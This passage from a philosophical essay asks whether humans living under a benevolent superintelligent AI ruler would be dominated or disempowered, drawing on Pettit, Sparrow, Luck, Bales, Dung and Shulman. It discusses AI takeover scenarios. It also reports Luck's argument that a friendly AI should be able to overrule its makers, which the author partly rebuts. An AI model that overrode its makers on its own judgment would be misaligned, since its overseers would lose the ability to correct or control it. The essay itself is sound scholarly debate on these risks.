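- Its makers might guarantee that it never wants to harm us. It would still be true that it could if it wanted to, so we would still depend on its wishes.
- Its makers might make it unable even to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could do this to a superintelligence, and points out that it would also lock in any mistake about what our interests are.

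He adds that people who live at someone's mercy learn to flatter, and find it hard to make plans while they worry about how the powerful will react. Pettit's sign of freedom is that people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. This harm would probably be worse under a human ruler, whose moods could change and whom flattery might please. If an AI's concern for people didn't depend on how they behaved, flattering it wouldn't help them, although they might do it anyway.

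Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, could interfere in anybody's life and nobody could resist him. If domination is always bad, we should hope that even a perfectly good God doesn't exist. Luck suggests that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to stop us for the right reasons. He imagines a decadent humanity about to destroy every alien civilisation. A friendly AI could prevent the massacre only if it could overrule its makers. Parents also dominate their children, and few people want to end parental authority.

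The example of the aliens shows that somebody should be able to stop a massacre, but not that this power should belong to a single agent that nobody else can stop. The comparison with parents has a similar problem. Courts can remove a child from cruel parents, and children grow up, but permanently disempowered humans would never become independent. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

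Whether the survivors would have any power also depends on what "power" means. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes AIs gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. If a ruling AI always did what people chose, they would have power in the sense that their choices would settle what happened, but not in Pettit's sense, because the AI could stop deferring to them at any time. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, counts extinction as a form of permanent disempowerment, so the term covers both people living comfortably under an AI's rule and everyone being dead.

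Many people would object to that, because they care far more about staying alive than about who is in charge. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said he would like to be the family pet and have everything taken care of. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI researcher Carl Shulman argues that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thinks it would be misleading to tell people they will almost certainly die if humanity is more likely to survive with a small share of the universe. Soares suspects that people who say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones would find on reflection that they were mistaken.

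I think Shulman is right about most people's priorities. Almost everyone today has no say in what happens to other galaxies and little say in what their own government does, yet they don't regard their lives as ruined. Pettit's account doesn't imply that domination is as bad as death. A well-run preserved Earth would be a far better place to live than many countries are today.

But having a say also protects welfare. People without one can't correct the ruler if it misjudges what they need, or replace it if its concern for them fades. How much this matters depends on the timescale. If the ruler has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ceasing to care, as in the earlier example, a person who lives another century has a one-in-10,000 chance of seeing it happen. Most people would accept that risk in exchange for a cure for every disease. Over ten million years, the chance that the concern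 lasts is about one in 22,000. Someone could therefore reasonably call this good treatment for themselves but a postponed disaster for their distant descendants.

A ruler could make people free in Pettit's sense only by giving up its ability to interfere with them, for instance by letting them settle, unguarded, in a galaxy cluster that will one day be out of its reach.
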